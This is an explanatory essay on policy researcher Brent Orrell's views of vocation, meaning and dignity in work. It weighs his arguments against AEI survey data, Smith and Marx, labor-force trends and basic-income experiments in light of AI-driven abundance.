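# Brent Orrell on work, meaning and human dignity in an age of AI

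## What Orrell thinks work gives a person

Brent Orrell is an American policy researcher who writes about job training, careers and the effects of artificial intelligence on work. His central claim is that a job gives a person purpose, daily structure, company and social standing as well as pay. He expects these non-monetary benefits to matter more as societies grow richer and fewer people have to work to survive. He relies most on the idea of vocation, meaning work as a calling that fits a person's lasting interests and serves other people.

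Orrell grew up in an Oregon town of about 2,000 people and took a history degree at the University of Oregon. He then spent 22 years in government, 14 of them in Congress as legislative assistant, legislative director and chief of staff, according to The EvoLLLution's short profile, *Brent Orrell*. In 2001 he joined the George W. Bush administration to run the Labor Department's new center for faith-based and community groups. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Biography of Deputy Assistant Secretary* (2008) credits him with Ready4Work, a three-year program that worked through such groups to help people leaving prison find jobs. He is now a senior fellow at the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank in Washington, where he pays special attention to "disconnected and disadvantaged populations", according to New America's *Brent Orrell*. He arrived in Washington a convinced progressive,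 but in November 2023 he told Juliette Sellgren, host of the podcast The Great Antidote, that he had ended up in more of a libertarian camp, believing that the good life comes from individual people and their passions and not from the state. He said working inside government changed his mind because he saw how little it often did for the people who depended on it most. In the same interview, though, he praised a public program that sends nurses to visit new mothers.

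### Vocation

*Vocation* (AdamSmithWorks, 2023), subtitled "A Cure for Burnout", is the most compact statement of his view. Lavery (2024), in *Brent Orrell on Dignity and Work*, credits it to Orrell and David Veldran. They were answering Arthur Brooks, a former president of AEI, who had advised tired workers to put firmer boundaries between work and the rest of life. Orrell and Veldran thought this left out the choice of work itself. They wrote that time spent on a task one loves is the best protection against burnout, and that a career chosen on purely practical grounds quickly leads to it. Their support is historical, and they give no figures on burnout.

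The word "vocation" comes from the Latin *vocare*, to call. In early Christianity, monks, nuns and priests had vocations because they believed God had called them to prayer and service. At the Reformation the term widened to cover almost any labor done from a sense of duty and for the good of neighbors. Waalkes, a professor of international politics who has written on Christian ideas of calling, traces this change to Martin Luther, who translated the Greek for "calling" in a verse of Paul's first letter to the Corinthians as *Beruf*, a German word for an occupation or station, so a maid's housework could now please God more than a monk's fasting.

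Orrell and Veldran don't discuss how Luther's idea of a calling differs from the modern one. Luther's maid did not choose her calling, which was the station she found herself in, and John Calvin read the same verse as telling people to stick to their trades. Waalkes traces the idea that a calling should suit one's own gifts to the Quakers and other mystics who listened for an inner voice. In the modern American middle-class version, which combines the two, people should do what they love and do some good with it. Orrell's idea of vocation is this combined version. It depends more on a person's circumstances than Luther's did, since people need options to look for a job that fits them, while anyone can do a given job dutifully.

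### Smith and Marx in their own words

Orrell and Veldran turn from theology to economics. Adam Smith defended markets and Karl Marx attacked them, but the AdamSmithWorks article reads Smith on "torpor" and Marx on "alienation" as both lamenting what happens to people who work only to survive and have no deeper connection to what they make. Because two such different thinkers agree, Orrell and Veldran conclude that work must have a meaning beyond its material rewards, and they are willing to call that meaning spiritual.

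Smith's text bears out only part of this. *Education of Workers*, a passage of *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), describes a man who spends his whole life on a few simple operations. He never meets a difficulty, so he loses the habit of thinking his way around one. The cause is monotony, whatever the worker's motive. Hunters, shepherds and farmers in poor societies were preoccupied with survival, yet in Smith's account they kept their wits because their days were varied. By the same reasoning, a man who loved making pinheads would still grow dull. Smith's remedy was parish schools, paid for partly by the public, to teach reading, writing and accounts, with some geometry and mechanics, rather than a better match between worker and job. He thought the laboring poor must sink into torpor "unless government takes some pains to prevent it", which makes him an awkward authority for Orrell, who looks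 for the good life outside the state.

Marx comes closer to what Orrell and Veldran report. In *Estranged Labour*, a manuscript of 1844, he holds that wage labor cuts workers off from what they make, which belongs to someone else, and from their own activity, which they experience as forced. It also cuts them off from one another and from free and conscious production, which he considered distinctively human. One of his complaints is that work has shrunk to a means of staying alive. He also wrote that human beings truly produce only when they are free of physical need, a line Orrell could use. But Marx ties all of this to private property, which lets one person own what another makes. An engineer who loves her job at a company owned by shareholders is still alienated in his sense, and reflecting on her interests will not change that. Higher pay would not help either, since Marx dismissed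 a forced rise in wages as "better payment for the slave".

Scholars have long disagreed about how close Smith and Marx are. Werhane (2019), in *Freedom, commodification, and the alienation of labor*, finds that Smith does recognize alienation in the torpor passage. Spencer treats their views as antithetical, partly because Marx stressed class and Smith did not, and faults Smith for assuming that work must degrade. Orrell and Veldran therefore have some scholarly support for pairing the two, and they acknowledge that Smith and Marx held opposite views of capitalism. They fairly attribute to both men the limited claim that bad work harms people in ways a wage does not repair, but they are not fair to either man's explanation of why, and any cure depends on that explanation. Smith's diagnosis supports schooling and Marx's supports an end to private property, but neither supports choosing a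 career by one's deepest interests.

Orrell and Veldran argue from this history that people have a need that wages don't meet. They call what meets it "psychic income", meaning the satisfaction a person gets from an activity apart from any pay. In their view, humans evolved amid scarcity and danger, and struggle is part of how people find meaning. If machines make life easier, people will still have this need and will have to arrange their lives to meet it.

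In *Unemployment Benefits and the Real Value of Work*, a Law & Liberty essay from the first months of the Covid pandemic, Orrell wrote that beyond the money, half the value of work lies in meaning and half in contact with coworkers and customers, who meet a need for esteem and human warmth. He expected most laid-off Americans to return to their jobs because they missed both, even though emergency benefits paid some of them more than their wages had.

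### Maslow's hierarchy

Orrell uses the hierarchy of needs to explain why the need for meaning should grow as people get richer. Abraham Maslow, an American psychologist, proposed in 1943 that human needs come in layers, with food and shelter at the bottom, followed by safety, love and belonging, esteem, and finally self-actualization, the wish to become what one is capable of being. On the usual reading, people turn to a higher layer once they have more or less satisfied the ones below it. Orrell said on The Great Antidote that no part of the hierarchy is optional, so meaning is a need in the full sense, and it becomes more important as the lower needs ease. In *Is this your last "job"?* (Frazier and Orrell, 2026), an episode of the Scaling Laws podcast, he said that it is very hard to starve or freeze to death in the United States, and that for most people the real tasks of life are now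 at the top of the hierarchy.

The evidence for Maslow's theory is better than his critics sometimes allow, though it does not support arranging needs in a pyramid. Ed Diener, a psychologist at the University of Illinois, led a team that used Gallup World Poll data collected in 123 countries between 2005 and 2010. The questions covered money, food, shelter, safety, social support, respect, self-direction, mastery, and good and bad feelings. Diener told the University of Illinois News Bureau that the theory was "largely correct", since meeting these needs went along with happiness in cultures all over the world. But people could report good relationships and self-actualization even when their basic and safety needs were not fully met.

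The first finding fits Orrell's view that every level counts. The second is harder to reconcile with his claim that meaning becomes people's main burden once their survival is secure, because Diener's respondents sought meaning before then. The study also reports correlations and covers needs in general, so it cannot show that a paid job meets them.

Orrell also tends to go from the pyramid's survival layer straight to self-actualization, skipping safety, which for a working adult includes knowing that next month's rent is covered. A person can have enough to eat and still lack that security. Skipping this layer is in some tension with his own research. AEI's *The Social Workplace*, part of his series of workplace surveys, reported significant economic anxiety among younger workers, with more of it among the less educated.

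### Choosing a problem before a job

Orrell's career advice starts with the question of what to do with one's life. In his conversation with Frazier, he tells students to relax first, because an economy as large as America's will have a place for them somewhere. Then they should ask, in the episode's words, "What's the problem that I want to solve?" The answer should come from what they do without being coerced. Next they work out which skills the problem requires, then where in the economy those skills are in demand, and only then look at courses and degrees. He thinks income, job titles and single skills are the wrong place to begin, and cites coding, once seen as a sure route to a good career, as a warning.

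On The Great Antidote, Orrell suggested that students who cannot say what interests them notice which kind of newspaper story they always stop to read. He calls the rival approach the "drunk uncle question", after the relative at Thanksgiving who hears that you study English literature and asks what you are going to do with it.

Ana and Ben are two invented students choosing a major. Ana keeps reading about old people who return to the hospital within a month of leaving, and she decides to work on that problem. Solving it requires following a discharge plan, talking to frightened families and knowing enough statistics to see who comes back and why. Hospitals, home-care firms and insurers all hire people with these skills. She studies nursing and some statistics, and her first job pays $60,000 a year. Ben sorts majors by starting salary and chooses computer science, and his first job pays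 $90,000.

Ben earns $30,000 a year more than Ana, so she chose well only if her extra psychic income is worth at least that much to her every year the gap lasts. Orrell would add that Ben's lead is fragile. If employers stop paying for the kind of code he writes, he has a skill but no problem to apply it to, while Ana can switch tools and keep working on readmissions. This seems the best argument for the advice, though it has little to do with meaning and would appeal even to someone who cared only about staying employed.

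It isn't decisive, because Ben can put his extra money toward retraining and may come to love programming once he is good at it, while Ana's problem might have been one that nobody pays to solve. Something similar happened to Orrell. He left Oregon meaning to work on foreign policy, but found himself competing with Ivy League PhDs for badly paid junior posts. He fell back on another lasting interest, the history of cities, which led him to the subject of poverty and then to job training. He tells this as a story about following one's interests, which it is, but he couldn't find demand for his first one.

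### Is a calling a luxury?

The obvious objection is that all of this suits people with degrees and savings. Orrell and Veldran raise it in the AdamSmithWorks article, conceding that many people see passion and calling as luxury goods for over-educated elites. They reply that it is time to take calling seriously, as something that matters as much as a paycheck, but this only restates their conclusion.

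Waalkes makes the complaint from inside the Christian tradition. He writes that talk of lifelong meaningful work sounds smug next to the plight of people who work merely to eat. It also offers little to the 55 percent of Americans who, by his count, have no paid job, including retired people, prisoners, disabled people and parents at home. He says it makes humble work look worse too, and admits that he cringed when a history graduate made his burrito.

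Orrell has better material elsewhere, and together with other research it is a decent answer to the charge that only the educated *want* meaningful work. In Law & Liberty he described a sanitation worker, the subject of a news report, who loves getting up early, keeping to an exacting timetable and knowing that his community relies on him. The AEI study found that young workers look for purpose in a job whatever their level of education. Diener found that people short of the basics still reported self-actualization. Nikolova (2025), in *Work Orientations and Economics*, describes a scheme from psychology in which people treat work as a paycheck, a career or a calling, and notes that many hold a mix, so someone who works for the money may well want something else from the job too.

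The problem-first question does much less for someone who cannot choose. A home-care aide might earn $16 an hour, about $33,000 a year full time, and have two possible employers on her bus route. To act on the question, she would need to be able to wait for a better match, pay for training and survive a wrong guess. In a 2020 essay, Orrell cites a study in which money stopped adding much to happiness at around $75,000 a year. If that is right, she earns far too little to rank pay second.

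The sanitation worker's example does not support the advice either. Nothing in Orrell's account suggests that the man chose refuse collection because it matched his deepest interests. He found worth in a job he already had, one with a regular round, a visible result and a public that would notice if he stopped coming. He is closer to Luther's maid than to Ana. His employer also controls much of what he enjoys. If the employer replaced the round with a few identical motions, on a shift that changed every week, the torpor Smith described seems more likely, however willing the worker.

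Orrell is probably right about what people with few options need, but his career advice does not tell them how to get it. He comes closer to helping them when he tells his and Frazier's listeners that even a job with no particular attraction can carry dignity, because it is how a person contributes and supports a family. The home-care aide can have that dignity without finding her calling, if her $16 an hour is enough to support a family.

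## What his surveys found about work and dignity

Orrell's main evidence on what people get from their jobs is a series of three AEI reports, *The Social Workplace: Social Capital, Human Dignity, and Work in America*. Social capital means the relationships and trust that let people help one another and act together. The reports show that most American workers get something from their jobs besides pay, and that people with degrees tend to get more of it. The reports can't show that work itself makes people better off.

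### One survey and 41 interviews

All three volumes draw on the American Perspectives Survey of June 2022. AEI's polling arm, the Survey Center on American Life, asked 5,037 adults about jobs, friends and bosses, in English and Spanish. Of these adults, 2,638 had jobs. The respondents belonged to a standing online panel that the polling firm Ipsos recruits at random from telephone numbers and home addresses, supplying a computer to anyone who needs one. AEI gives a margin of error of 1.5 percentage points for the full sample, which implies about 2 points for workers alone and more for subgroups of workers.

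Orrell wrote the first volume (October 2022), on friendship and loneliness at work, with Daniel Cox, who directs the survey center, and Jessie Wall. Cox, Orrell, Kyle Gray and Wall used the same survey for the second (September 2023), on pay, job fit and what people look for in a job. Orrell and Hunter Dixon based the third (April 2024) on interviews with 41 survey participants aged 22 to 29. Ipsos staff conducted the interviews in the spring of 2023, and AEI researchers used the transcripts to score each person from 1 to 5 on flexibility, purpose and economic anxiety. Orrell then edited a compendium of the three (2024), which adds an introduction but no new data.

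The Survey Center on American Life's *June 2022 American Perspectives Survey* (2023), the public page for the raw data, describes the survey's aim as explaining why work is "more often than not, the center of life for Americans", which assumes a good deal about how central work is. Asked whether their work was an important part of who they are, 30 percent of workers said this described them very well and 41 percent said somewhat well.

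### Friends at work

Orrell, Cox and Wall think the workplace now fills part of the gap left by the decline of other places where Americans used to meet. Only 29 percent of adults in their survey attend religious services at least once a month, and 13 percent volunteer that often. Forty-two percent of adults had made a close friend at their own workplace, and another 10 percent had made one through a partner's. AEI's first volume counts both groups and ranks work above every other source of close friends. Without the partner's workplace, work falls just behind school, where 44 percent had made a close friend. Neighborhoods (30 percent) and places of worship (21 percent) came well behind.

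In an earlier survey by the same center, Cox (2021) found that 58 percent of Americans considered good friends essential to a fulfilling life, more than chose anything else. But most friendships at work are not close. Of current workers, 26 percent had a close friend there, 52 percent had friends but no close ones, and 15 percent had none. More than half seldom or never saw colleagues outside working hours. Pew Research Center's *How Americans View Their Jobs* (2023) found that a majority of workers had at least one close friend at work, so the result seems to depend heavily on how pollsters ask the question. The two surveys' results were closer on job satisfaction, with 56 percent of workers very or completely satisfied in AEI's and about half extremely or very satisfied in Pew's.

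Workers with a close friend on the job gave better reports of their working lives than workers with no friends there:

| | Close friend at work | No friends at work |
|---|---|---|
| Very or completely satisfied with the job | 62% | 37% |
| Find a great deal of meaning in it | 47% | 21% |
| Feel valued almost every day | 56% | 27% |
| Feel excited or engaged almost every day | 45% | 19% |
| Felt lonely at least a few times in the past week | 20% | 36% |

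Workers who had friends but no close ones were almost as satisfied as the first group, at 58 percent, though only 35 percent of them found a great deal of meaning in the job.

These large gaps are what Orrell's account would predict, but they would also appear if cheerful, sociable people made friends wherever they went. Among workers with a close friend at work, 68 percent had at least four close friends in all, compared with 38 percent of those with no friends at work. Orrell, Cox and Wall concede that this may reflect a general propensity for social connection. They are less careful about turnover. Sixteen percent of workers with close friends at work were looking for a new job, compared with 27 percent of those without, and from this they conclude that such friendships appear "to significantly reduce workforce churn". Yet they also report that 37 percent of people with 20 years at one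 employer had close friends there, compared with 15 percent of people in their first year, and they admit that friendships may take time. People who have been in a job for 20 years may also have other reasons to stay, such as a pension. The friendship figures are not adjusted for tenure, age or income.

The results for remote workers give some reason to doubt that friendship at work does as much good as the table suggests. Only 16 percent of remote workers had close friends among their coworkers, compared with 30 percent of people working in person, yet they were about as satisfied with their coworkers and slightly more satisfied with their jobs. They were also happier with the time they spent with family (62 percent against 48 percent), and somewhat more of them had made a close friend in the neighborhood. Remote jobs go disproportionately to graduates, which may hide some harm from having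 fewer friends at work. Still, it seems possible that many people who see less of their colleagues find company elsewhere.

Nearly half of the people in the survey had no job, but the volumes never compare their loneliness or sense of purpose with that of workers, which is the comparison that matters most for Orrell's argument. Even that comparison would prove little, since illness can make a person lose both a job and friends. To learn how work affects people, researchers would have to follow similar people as some gain work and others lose it, or run experiments that give some people jobs and others cash.

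### What people want from a job

AEI's second volume gives the share of people who called each feature very important, or one of the most important things, in choosing a job. Flexibility to balance work and personal life came first, at 78 percent, followed by a workplace "welcoming for people like you" (72 percent), chances for promotion (55 percent), high pay (53 percent), a job that others respect (51 percent), a meaningful contribution to society (49 percent) and helping others (46 percent). Remote work came last, at 35 percent.

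Orrell and Dixon interpreted these answers in *The ‘social workplace’ and why it matters to Zoomers* (Deseret News, 2024). They wrote that pay lags, and that while money gives people what they need to live, belonging helps them thrive. The survey only weakly supports this. People rated each feature separately, so nobody had to give up one to get another. "High-paying" also differs from "enough to live on", and a person who would refuse any job that didn't cover the rent could honestly call high pay only somewhat important. A welcoming workplace is not quite the same as friendship, either. Black women (81 percent) cared about a welcoming workplace much more than white men did (64 percent), which suggests that some respondents were thinking about prejudice.

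The 53 percent figure for pay probably also understates how much workers value it. AEI presents the list as the views of workers, but its 78 percent for flexibility can't be an average of the figures elsewhere in the same volume, which are 82 percent for gig workers and 83 percent for other workers. The totals most likely include retired people, who care less about both pay and flexibility. Among people under 50, 62 percent rated high pay as at least very important, as did at least 70 percent of fathers with children under 18. The share was 40 percent among white women and 65 percent among Hispanic women.

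Fair pay was also linked to job satisfaction. Of workers who said that being paid fairly described their job very well, 80 percent were very or completely satisfied with it, a higher share than among those with a close friend at work. Again, this is only a correlation, and fair pay may please people partly because they see it as a sign of respect.

The survey's date also matters because employers were short of workers in June 2022. Orrell told Sellgren the following year that the shortage was giving employees more bargaining power. People who expect to find another job easily can worry less about pay. The survey also came five months before ChatGPT's release, and people might answer the same questions differently now.

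Orrell's idea of vocation involves lasting interests, and the closest survey question asked whether a job suits one's "personal interests and abilities". Thirty-nine percent of workers said this described their job very well, and another 42 percent said somewhat well. The share saying "very well" rises from 30 percent of workers under 30 to 59 percent of those 65 and older. Orrell and Dixon, discussing a similar rise in satisfaction, suggest that older people have had time to find their vocation. Some probably have, but people over 65 whose jobs suit them badly also tend to retire, which removes them from the figures.

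Service to others matters a great deal to about half of the respondents, well below the share who want flexibility. When Orrell and Dixon asked what flexibility meant, the young people in AEI's third volume mostly talked about time for family, friends, exercise and hobbies. For one warehouse worker on ten-hour shifts, it included being able to look up repairs for his girlfriend's Jeep while on the clock.

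So the most popular feature of a job is the room it leaves for the rest of life. This is closer to Arthur Brooks's advice about boundaries than to the AdamSmithWorks essay that answered him. A finding in the first volume also favors Brooks's view. Of workers who very often think about work in their free time, 23 percent felt anxious almost every day, compared with 9 percent of those who don't think about it at all. People can love a job and still want time away from it, but these answers give little reason to think that loving the job is the best protection against burnout.

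### Who gets the good jobs

The benefits Orrell values are spread unevenly by education. Among college-educated workers, 57 percent had had a mentor, compared with 31 percent of workers with no education beyond high school. Graduates were more likely to feel free to deal with a personal matter during the day (53 percent versus 34 percent) and less likely to have an irregular schedule (34 percent versus 47 percent). Employers had offered flexible work-from-home arrangements to 37 percent of graduates and 12 percent of the high school group.

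Answers also varied by type of job. In what AEI calls the knowledge economy, which includes finance, media and professional services, 51 percent of workers said their employer had held a social event in the past year, compared with 26 percent in a group that includes shops, transport, construction and restaurants. But only 47 percent of knowledge economy workers said making a meaningful contribution to society was very important to them, compared with 66 percent of government workers and 56 percent of those in fields such as health care and teaching.

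Cox, Orrell and their colleagues acknowledge that workers with less education get less attention and support at work, which reinforces the disadvantage they started with. This is an important qualification to general praise of work, because it means the benefits depend on the job. Attachment to work varies much less with education. About 70 percent of workers with a high school education or less said that their work was an important part of who they are, roughly the same as among people with bachelor's degrees.

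The interviews suggest how workers themselves experience this, though 41 people are too few for firm comparisons. The third volume reports that young workers seek purpose whatever their education, but it also has a heading that reads "College-Educated Workers Rate Purpose in Work More Highly". Both could be true if nearly everyone wants purpose and graduates find it more often. Fifteen of the 41 reported high levels of anxiety about money. A degree alone made no meaningful difference, despite the emphasis on education in the volume's summary. Having a spouse did seem to make a difference, as only two of the ten married people were highly anxious about the near future.

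A 22-year-old library worker in a rural town comes closer to Orrell's idea of vocation than almost anyone else in the interviews. He grew up visiting the library, knows nearly everyone who comes in, and sees both his job and his piano playing as ways to serve others. He earns less than he would at the local gas station, which he can afford because he lives with his parents. Another young worker held two full-time jobs, worked weekends, and spent the little free time left with family. "Friends are nonexistent," this person said. The jobs took up the time that friendships need, and may have eroded the worker's social capital.

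### What counts as dignity

Every volume has "Human Dignity" in its title, but none defines the term. The second volume calls trust between workers and bosses "integral to fostering dignity on the job". In the Deseret News piece, Orrell and Dixon write that friendships formed around shared causes can add purpose and dignity to work and personal life. None of the survey questions reported in the volumes uses the word "dignity", so readers have to choose another measure as a proxy for it.

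Dignity at work could mean being treated decently by a boss. In AEI's survey, 79 percent of workers said their boss often trusted them to do their job, 61 percent often felt fairly treated, and 48 percent often felt appreciated. Among men with no more than a high school education, only 38 percent often felt appreciated. Pew Research Center asked more directly about respect, and 78 percent of workers said they got it all or most of the time. But dignity in this sense comes from the employer, and a job can fail to provide it.

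Pride is a better match for Orrell's remark that even an unattractive job can carry dignity, and the results on pride support him. 85 percent of workers said that being proud to tell people about their work described them at least somewhat well, as did about 80 percent of those with no education beyond high school. One interviewee, a 29-year-old accountant, said he works to provide for his wife and his dog, and that they give his life meaning. Orrell and Dixon count this as purpose, although their five-point scale puts "paycheck" and "core life purpose" at opposite ends.

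The pride question still leaves out anyone without a job, including a parent at home who may be just as proud of what she does. In an older sense, common in religious thought and human rights law, dignity is the inherent worth of every person. A job can't give anyone that kind of dignity, and a survey of workers could at most measure how well their employers respect it.

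## Why he doubts that income can replace work

Orrell's surveys provide little information about people without jobs, so his argument about them relies mostly on recent history, above all the long fall in the share of American men who work. He makes the argument in *Work in a World of Abundance* (2023), a short AEI blog post responding to a column by Michael Strain, AEI's head of economics.

In Project Syndicate's *The Jobless AI Future Is Still a Long Way Off* (2023), Strain argued that the fear of mass unemployment rests on a zero-sum picture of the economy. Orrell agrees, and told Sellgren that nobody listening at the time would live to see a future without work. But he is interested in Strain's question about whether, in the distant future, people who no longer had to earn a living would still get up each day to better themselves or would give in to boredom.

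Orrell's answer has four steps:

1. The United States is already rich enough, and its safety nets strong enough, for millions of men to live without working and without fearing for their survival.
2. Life without work can be disastrous for physical, mental and social health.
3. So meeting people's material needs does not by itself give them a good life.
4. If AI brings abundance, meaning that most people's needs are met with little or no work of their own, societies may have to value work for the purpose and structure it provides as well as for the money.

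If some men have enough to live on and are still miserable, then material security is clearly not sufficient. The claim that a job would give them what they lack goes further, and Orrell is careful about it. He writes that male disengagement is "perhaps" a sign of things to come. He also illustrates the worry with a novel by Neal Stephenson and one by Kazuo Ishiguro, which make it vivid but add no evidence.

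He was blunter in January 2026, when he told Frazier that "we are poorly adapted to abundance" and don't know what to do with ourselves in it. He also said the country made a horrible mistake during the automation and trade shocks of the 1980s, 1990s and early 2000s. He estimated that those shocks made 80 or 90 percent of Americans better off, but said they left millions behind, with no thought-through policy to help them find new work that offered meaning as well as income.

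### What this implies about basic income

A universal basic income is a regular cash payment to everyone, with no means test or work requirement. Orrell does not mention it in the abundance post or in his interviews with Sellgren and Frazier, so any scepticism about it is inferred from his argument. If material security doesn't supply meaning, a monthly payment won't either, but it could still be worth having to cover rent. In *De-Skilling the Knowledge Economy* (2025), he proposes measures that include training accounts and help with finding new jobs.

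Some of his AEI colleagues go further, making claims that Orrell's post does not. According to the Niskanen Center, Arthur Brooks often argued that the poor lack a feeling of being needed more than they lack money, and that for most people only work can provide that feeling. Kevin Corinth, an economist, expects a basic income to reduce work.

In his pandemic essay for Law & Liberty, Orrell said that laid-off workers would give up higher benefits to return to their jobs. If he was right, a basic income should do little harm, since people who get something from work besides pay would keep working. Three years later, he was worried about men who can stop working because their society is rich. Both could be true if only people with good jobs go back, but then bad jobs are at least part of the problem.

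### The men who stopped working

Some of the figures exaggerate the decline. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that 67 percent of men aged 16 and over were working or looking for work in April 2026, down from 73.5 percent two decades earlier. But men aged 16 and over include students and a growing number of retirees. *Economists have finally figured out a decades-long mystery* (Curtis, 2023) describes research that attributes part of younger men's absence from the labor force to longer schooling.

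Men aged 25 to 54 are a better test. Close to 97 percent of them were working or looking for work sixty years ago, compared with 88.5 percent in October 2022, according to Michigan Public's *Men are struggling* (2022). Orrell calls this a collapse, which seems too strong for a fall of about eight and a half points over that period. But he is right that millions of men are affected, since roughly seven million in that age group are outside the workforce. The American Institute for Boys and Men also found that the share of young men neither in school nor seeking work rose from 4 percent in 1990 to 8 percent in 2024. Betsey Stevenson, an economist at the University of Michigan, told the Inquirer that some men are "just dropping off the planet", neither studying nor looking after their children.

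It is less clear that wealth and safety nets explain why they left. Michigan Public reports that fewer than one in ten American jobs now require heavy physical work, and the Inquirer describes a mismatch between men's skills and the openings left after manufacturing, transportation and mining shed jobs. Healthy men without children also get little public support. Federal rules generally limit them to three months of food stamps in three years unless they work or train. Equitable Growth, a think tank, notes that many workers can't get unemployment insurance, and that a 2025 budget law made deep cuts to food stamps and Medicaid, the health program for people on low incomes.

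Families often pay instead. According to a Fortune article on these men, one in six men without a college degree lives with his parents, twice the share among graduates, and many stop working once they move in. The article attributes the move home to surging rents, so men who are there because they can't afford an apartment are a poor example of abundance.

Orrell told Frazier that only a tiny share of Americans go without food, shelter and warmth, and that these people have typically suffered severe trauma. The federal count found about 771,000 people homeless on one night in January 2024, or about 0.2 percent of the population. Food insecurity is more common. The U.S. Department of Agriculture classed 13.5 percent of households as food insecure in 2023, including 5.1 percent in which someone ate less at times because money was short. Orrell is right that Americans rarely starve, but many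 jobless men may lack money as well as purpose, so it is hard to tell which of the two is hurting them.

### Does joblessness make men ill?

The second step of Orrell's argument holds only if joblessness causes at least some of the harm. The White House's *Work Means More Than Making a Living* (2026), a chapter of the president's annual economic report, makes a similar argument and measures the harm of being out of work in years of life lost and relationships severed. But illness also pushes men out of jobs. The Daily Beast lists illness and disability, along with study, among the reasons younger men have left the workforce. Orrell seems to accept some of this. In October 2026 he and Keith Humphreys, a Stanford addiction researcher, published *Why So Many Men Aren't Working*, whose summary describes the problem as finding men "willing and able" to take the jobs that exist.

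Mass layoffs help to separate the two explanations, because a plant that closes lays off healthy and sick workers alike. Daniel Sullivan and Till von Wachter studied such layoffs in *Job Displacement and Mortality* (2009), using earnings and death records for Pennsylvania men who lost long-held jobs in the 1970s and 1980s. In the year after the layoff, the men's death rates were 50 to 100 percent higher than expected, and twenty years later they were still 10 to 15 percent higher. So losing a job does appear to damage health. But the men who lost the most earnings also tended to have the largest rise in mortality, which suggests that money was part of the reason. Someone who leaves work by choice, with a secure income, might fare much better than these men did.

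### Cash compared with a job

Reshmaan Hussam and three co-authors ran the experiment closest to Orrell's question in refugee camps in Bangladesh, and published it as *The Psychosocial Value of Employment* (2022). They divided 745 people into three groups: one received paid work, one received cash of equal value without working, and one served as a comparison. Work improved psychological well-being substantially more than cash did. Afterwards, 66 percent of the workers were willing to keep working for a time without pay.

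This strongly supports the view that a job can provide something that the same money can't, but it comes from an extreme setting. The refugees had little freedom to take jobs outside the camp and few other ways to fill a day, so the alternative to work was enforced idleness. An American with a basic income could take a course, coach a team or look for a different job.

OpenResearch, a nonprofit linked to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, ran a large trial of cash alone. The trial took place in Texas and Illinois between 2020 and 2023 (White, 2025, *From innovation to inequality*). One thousand people on low incomes received $1,000 a month for three years, and 2,000 others received $50 a month for comparison. In the first published results, in 2024, Eva Vivalt and colleagues found that the larger payment lowered the share of people in the workforce by 2 percentage points and cut work by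 1.3 to 1.4 hours a week. Recipients spent most of the freed time on leisure.

An AEI article on basic income reports that the payments brought large but short-lived improvements in stress and mental health, no improvement in physical health, and gains in financial health that were gone by the third year. Orrell could fairly cite the fading mental health gains as evidence. But nearly everyone who would have worked without the money kept working when they received it, so the trial mainly compared people who had more cash with people who had less, and it can't show what happens to someone who has an income but no job.

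Corinth, whom the same article quotes, objects that short-term payments probably understate the effect of a permanent national policy. That seems right, because few people would give up a career for money that stops after three years. He and Hannah Mayhew have since reviewed 122 guaranteed-income pilots for AEI. *What 122 Universal Basic Income Experiments Actually Show*, a Daily Economy article by opponents of the idea, concludes from the review that such payments do little to boost employment. That is a much weaker charge than saying they make large numbers of people stop working. Also, a local pilot that pays a few hundred residents can't show how attitudes to work would change if everyone got the money.

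### What workers say they would give up

In *What is Work For?*, Jacobs (2026) asked 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India directly about the choice between income and work. Google DeepMind, where he works, supported the survey. He sorted workers by their main motive, which was the work itself for a third, community for 23 percent, status for 17 percent, and pay and benefits for 26 percent. These shares hardly varied with income or between white-collar and blue-collar workers, which supports Orrell against the charge that only the well-off care about meaning.

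Jacobs then asked people how large a guaranteed income they would need to leave their jobs. One in five said they would stay even if offered 120 percent of their salary. Among those who work mainly because they value the work itself, nearly one in four said so. Jacobs concludes that a basic income may be necessary after an AI shock but could still fail to make up for what workers lose. Orrell's argument implies something similar.

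Most workers, however, would quit for a guaranteed income equal to their current salary, and many would accept less. The median amount they would accept was 70 percent of salary among people motivated by pay and 80 percent among those who value the work itself. Suppose two people earn $50,000 each. The first would quit for a guaranteed $35,000, and the second, who finds purpose in the job, for $40,000. The second worker values that purpose, but not enough to make up for the time and effort the job takes, since that worker would also accept a lower income to quit.

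These are answers to a hypothetical question, and a guaranteed income is attractive partly because no employer can take it away. People might also quit one job to do other work, or they might be wrong about what they would miss. Orrell's argument depends on something like this last possibility being true of many of them, and he effectively says so when he remarks that people are poorly adapted to abundance.

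### Finding work's benefits elsewhere

The economists Anton Korinek and Megan Juelfs (2022) model an economy in which machines earn more and more and human labor is worth less and less. They find that society should phase out work gradually, starting with people who produce little and dislike their jobs, because those people would lose the least by stopping. Everyone would need an income from another source, such as shares in the machines or public benefits. People who enjoy the structure and purpose of work could keep working for its own sake.

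Korinek and Juelfs see a reason for government to encourage work in two cases. First, work may benefit other people, for instance by creating friendships or keeping politics stable, and workers don't consider those benefits when deciding whether to quit. Second, workers may undervalue what the job does for themselves. A man might look forward to free time, for example, and find six months later that he has no reason to get dressed. Even in these cases, Korinek and Juelfs conjecture that in the long run it would be better to develop other ways of providing the same benefits.

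This is the hardest reply for Orrell to answer, because the people who would stop working first often get the least from their jobs now, apart from pay. He could respond that they would also lose standing, since everyone would know they were the first to be let go. And a conjecture about future institutions is little help to someone who loses his job before those institutions exist.

Daniel Susskind, an economist whom Orrell interviewed on his podcast in 2024, questions how closely work and meaning are linked. In *Work and meaning in the age of AI* (2023), he finds that the relationship varies greatly among workers and over time. He adds that choosing between a basic income and a job guarantee, under which the state offers work to anyone who wants it, depends on assumptions about that relationship that policymakers rarely state. If work were the only reliable source of meaning, Orrell's argument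 would favor the job guarantee, which fits poorly with his libertarian leanings. RealClearPolicy's *When Work and Meaning Part Ways* (2018) complains more bluntly that work often fails to provide the dignity and purpose Americans expect of it.

Unpaid activity can supply some of what a job does. A woman who looks after her father with dementia has a purpose, a strict daily timetable and someone who depends on her. She may have little company, and she gets less public recognition than a paid aide doing the same tasks. Orrell's idea of vocation doesn't require pay, so by his standard she may have one. He also told Frazier that filling "the meaning void" with a profession is something Americans do, which makes it sound more like a custom than a human necessity. Widerquist, in *The Fatal Trap UBI Boosters Keep Falling Into*, wants supporters of a basic income to attack that custom openly by rejecting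 the idea that people who work less are worth less.

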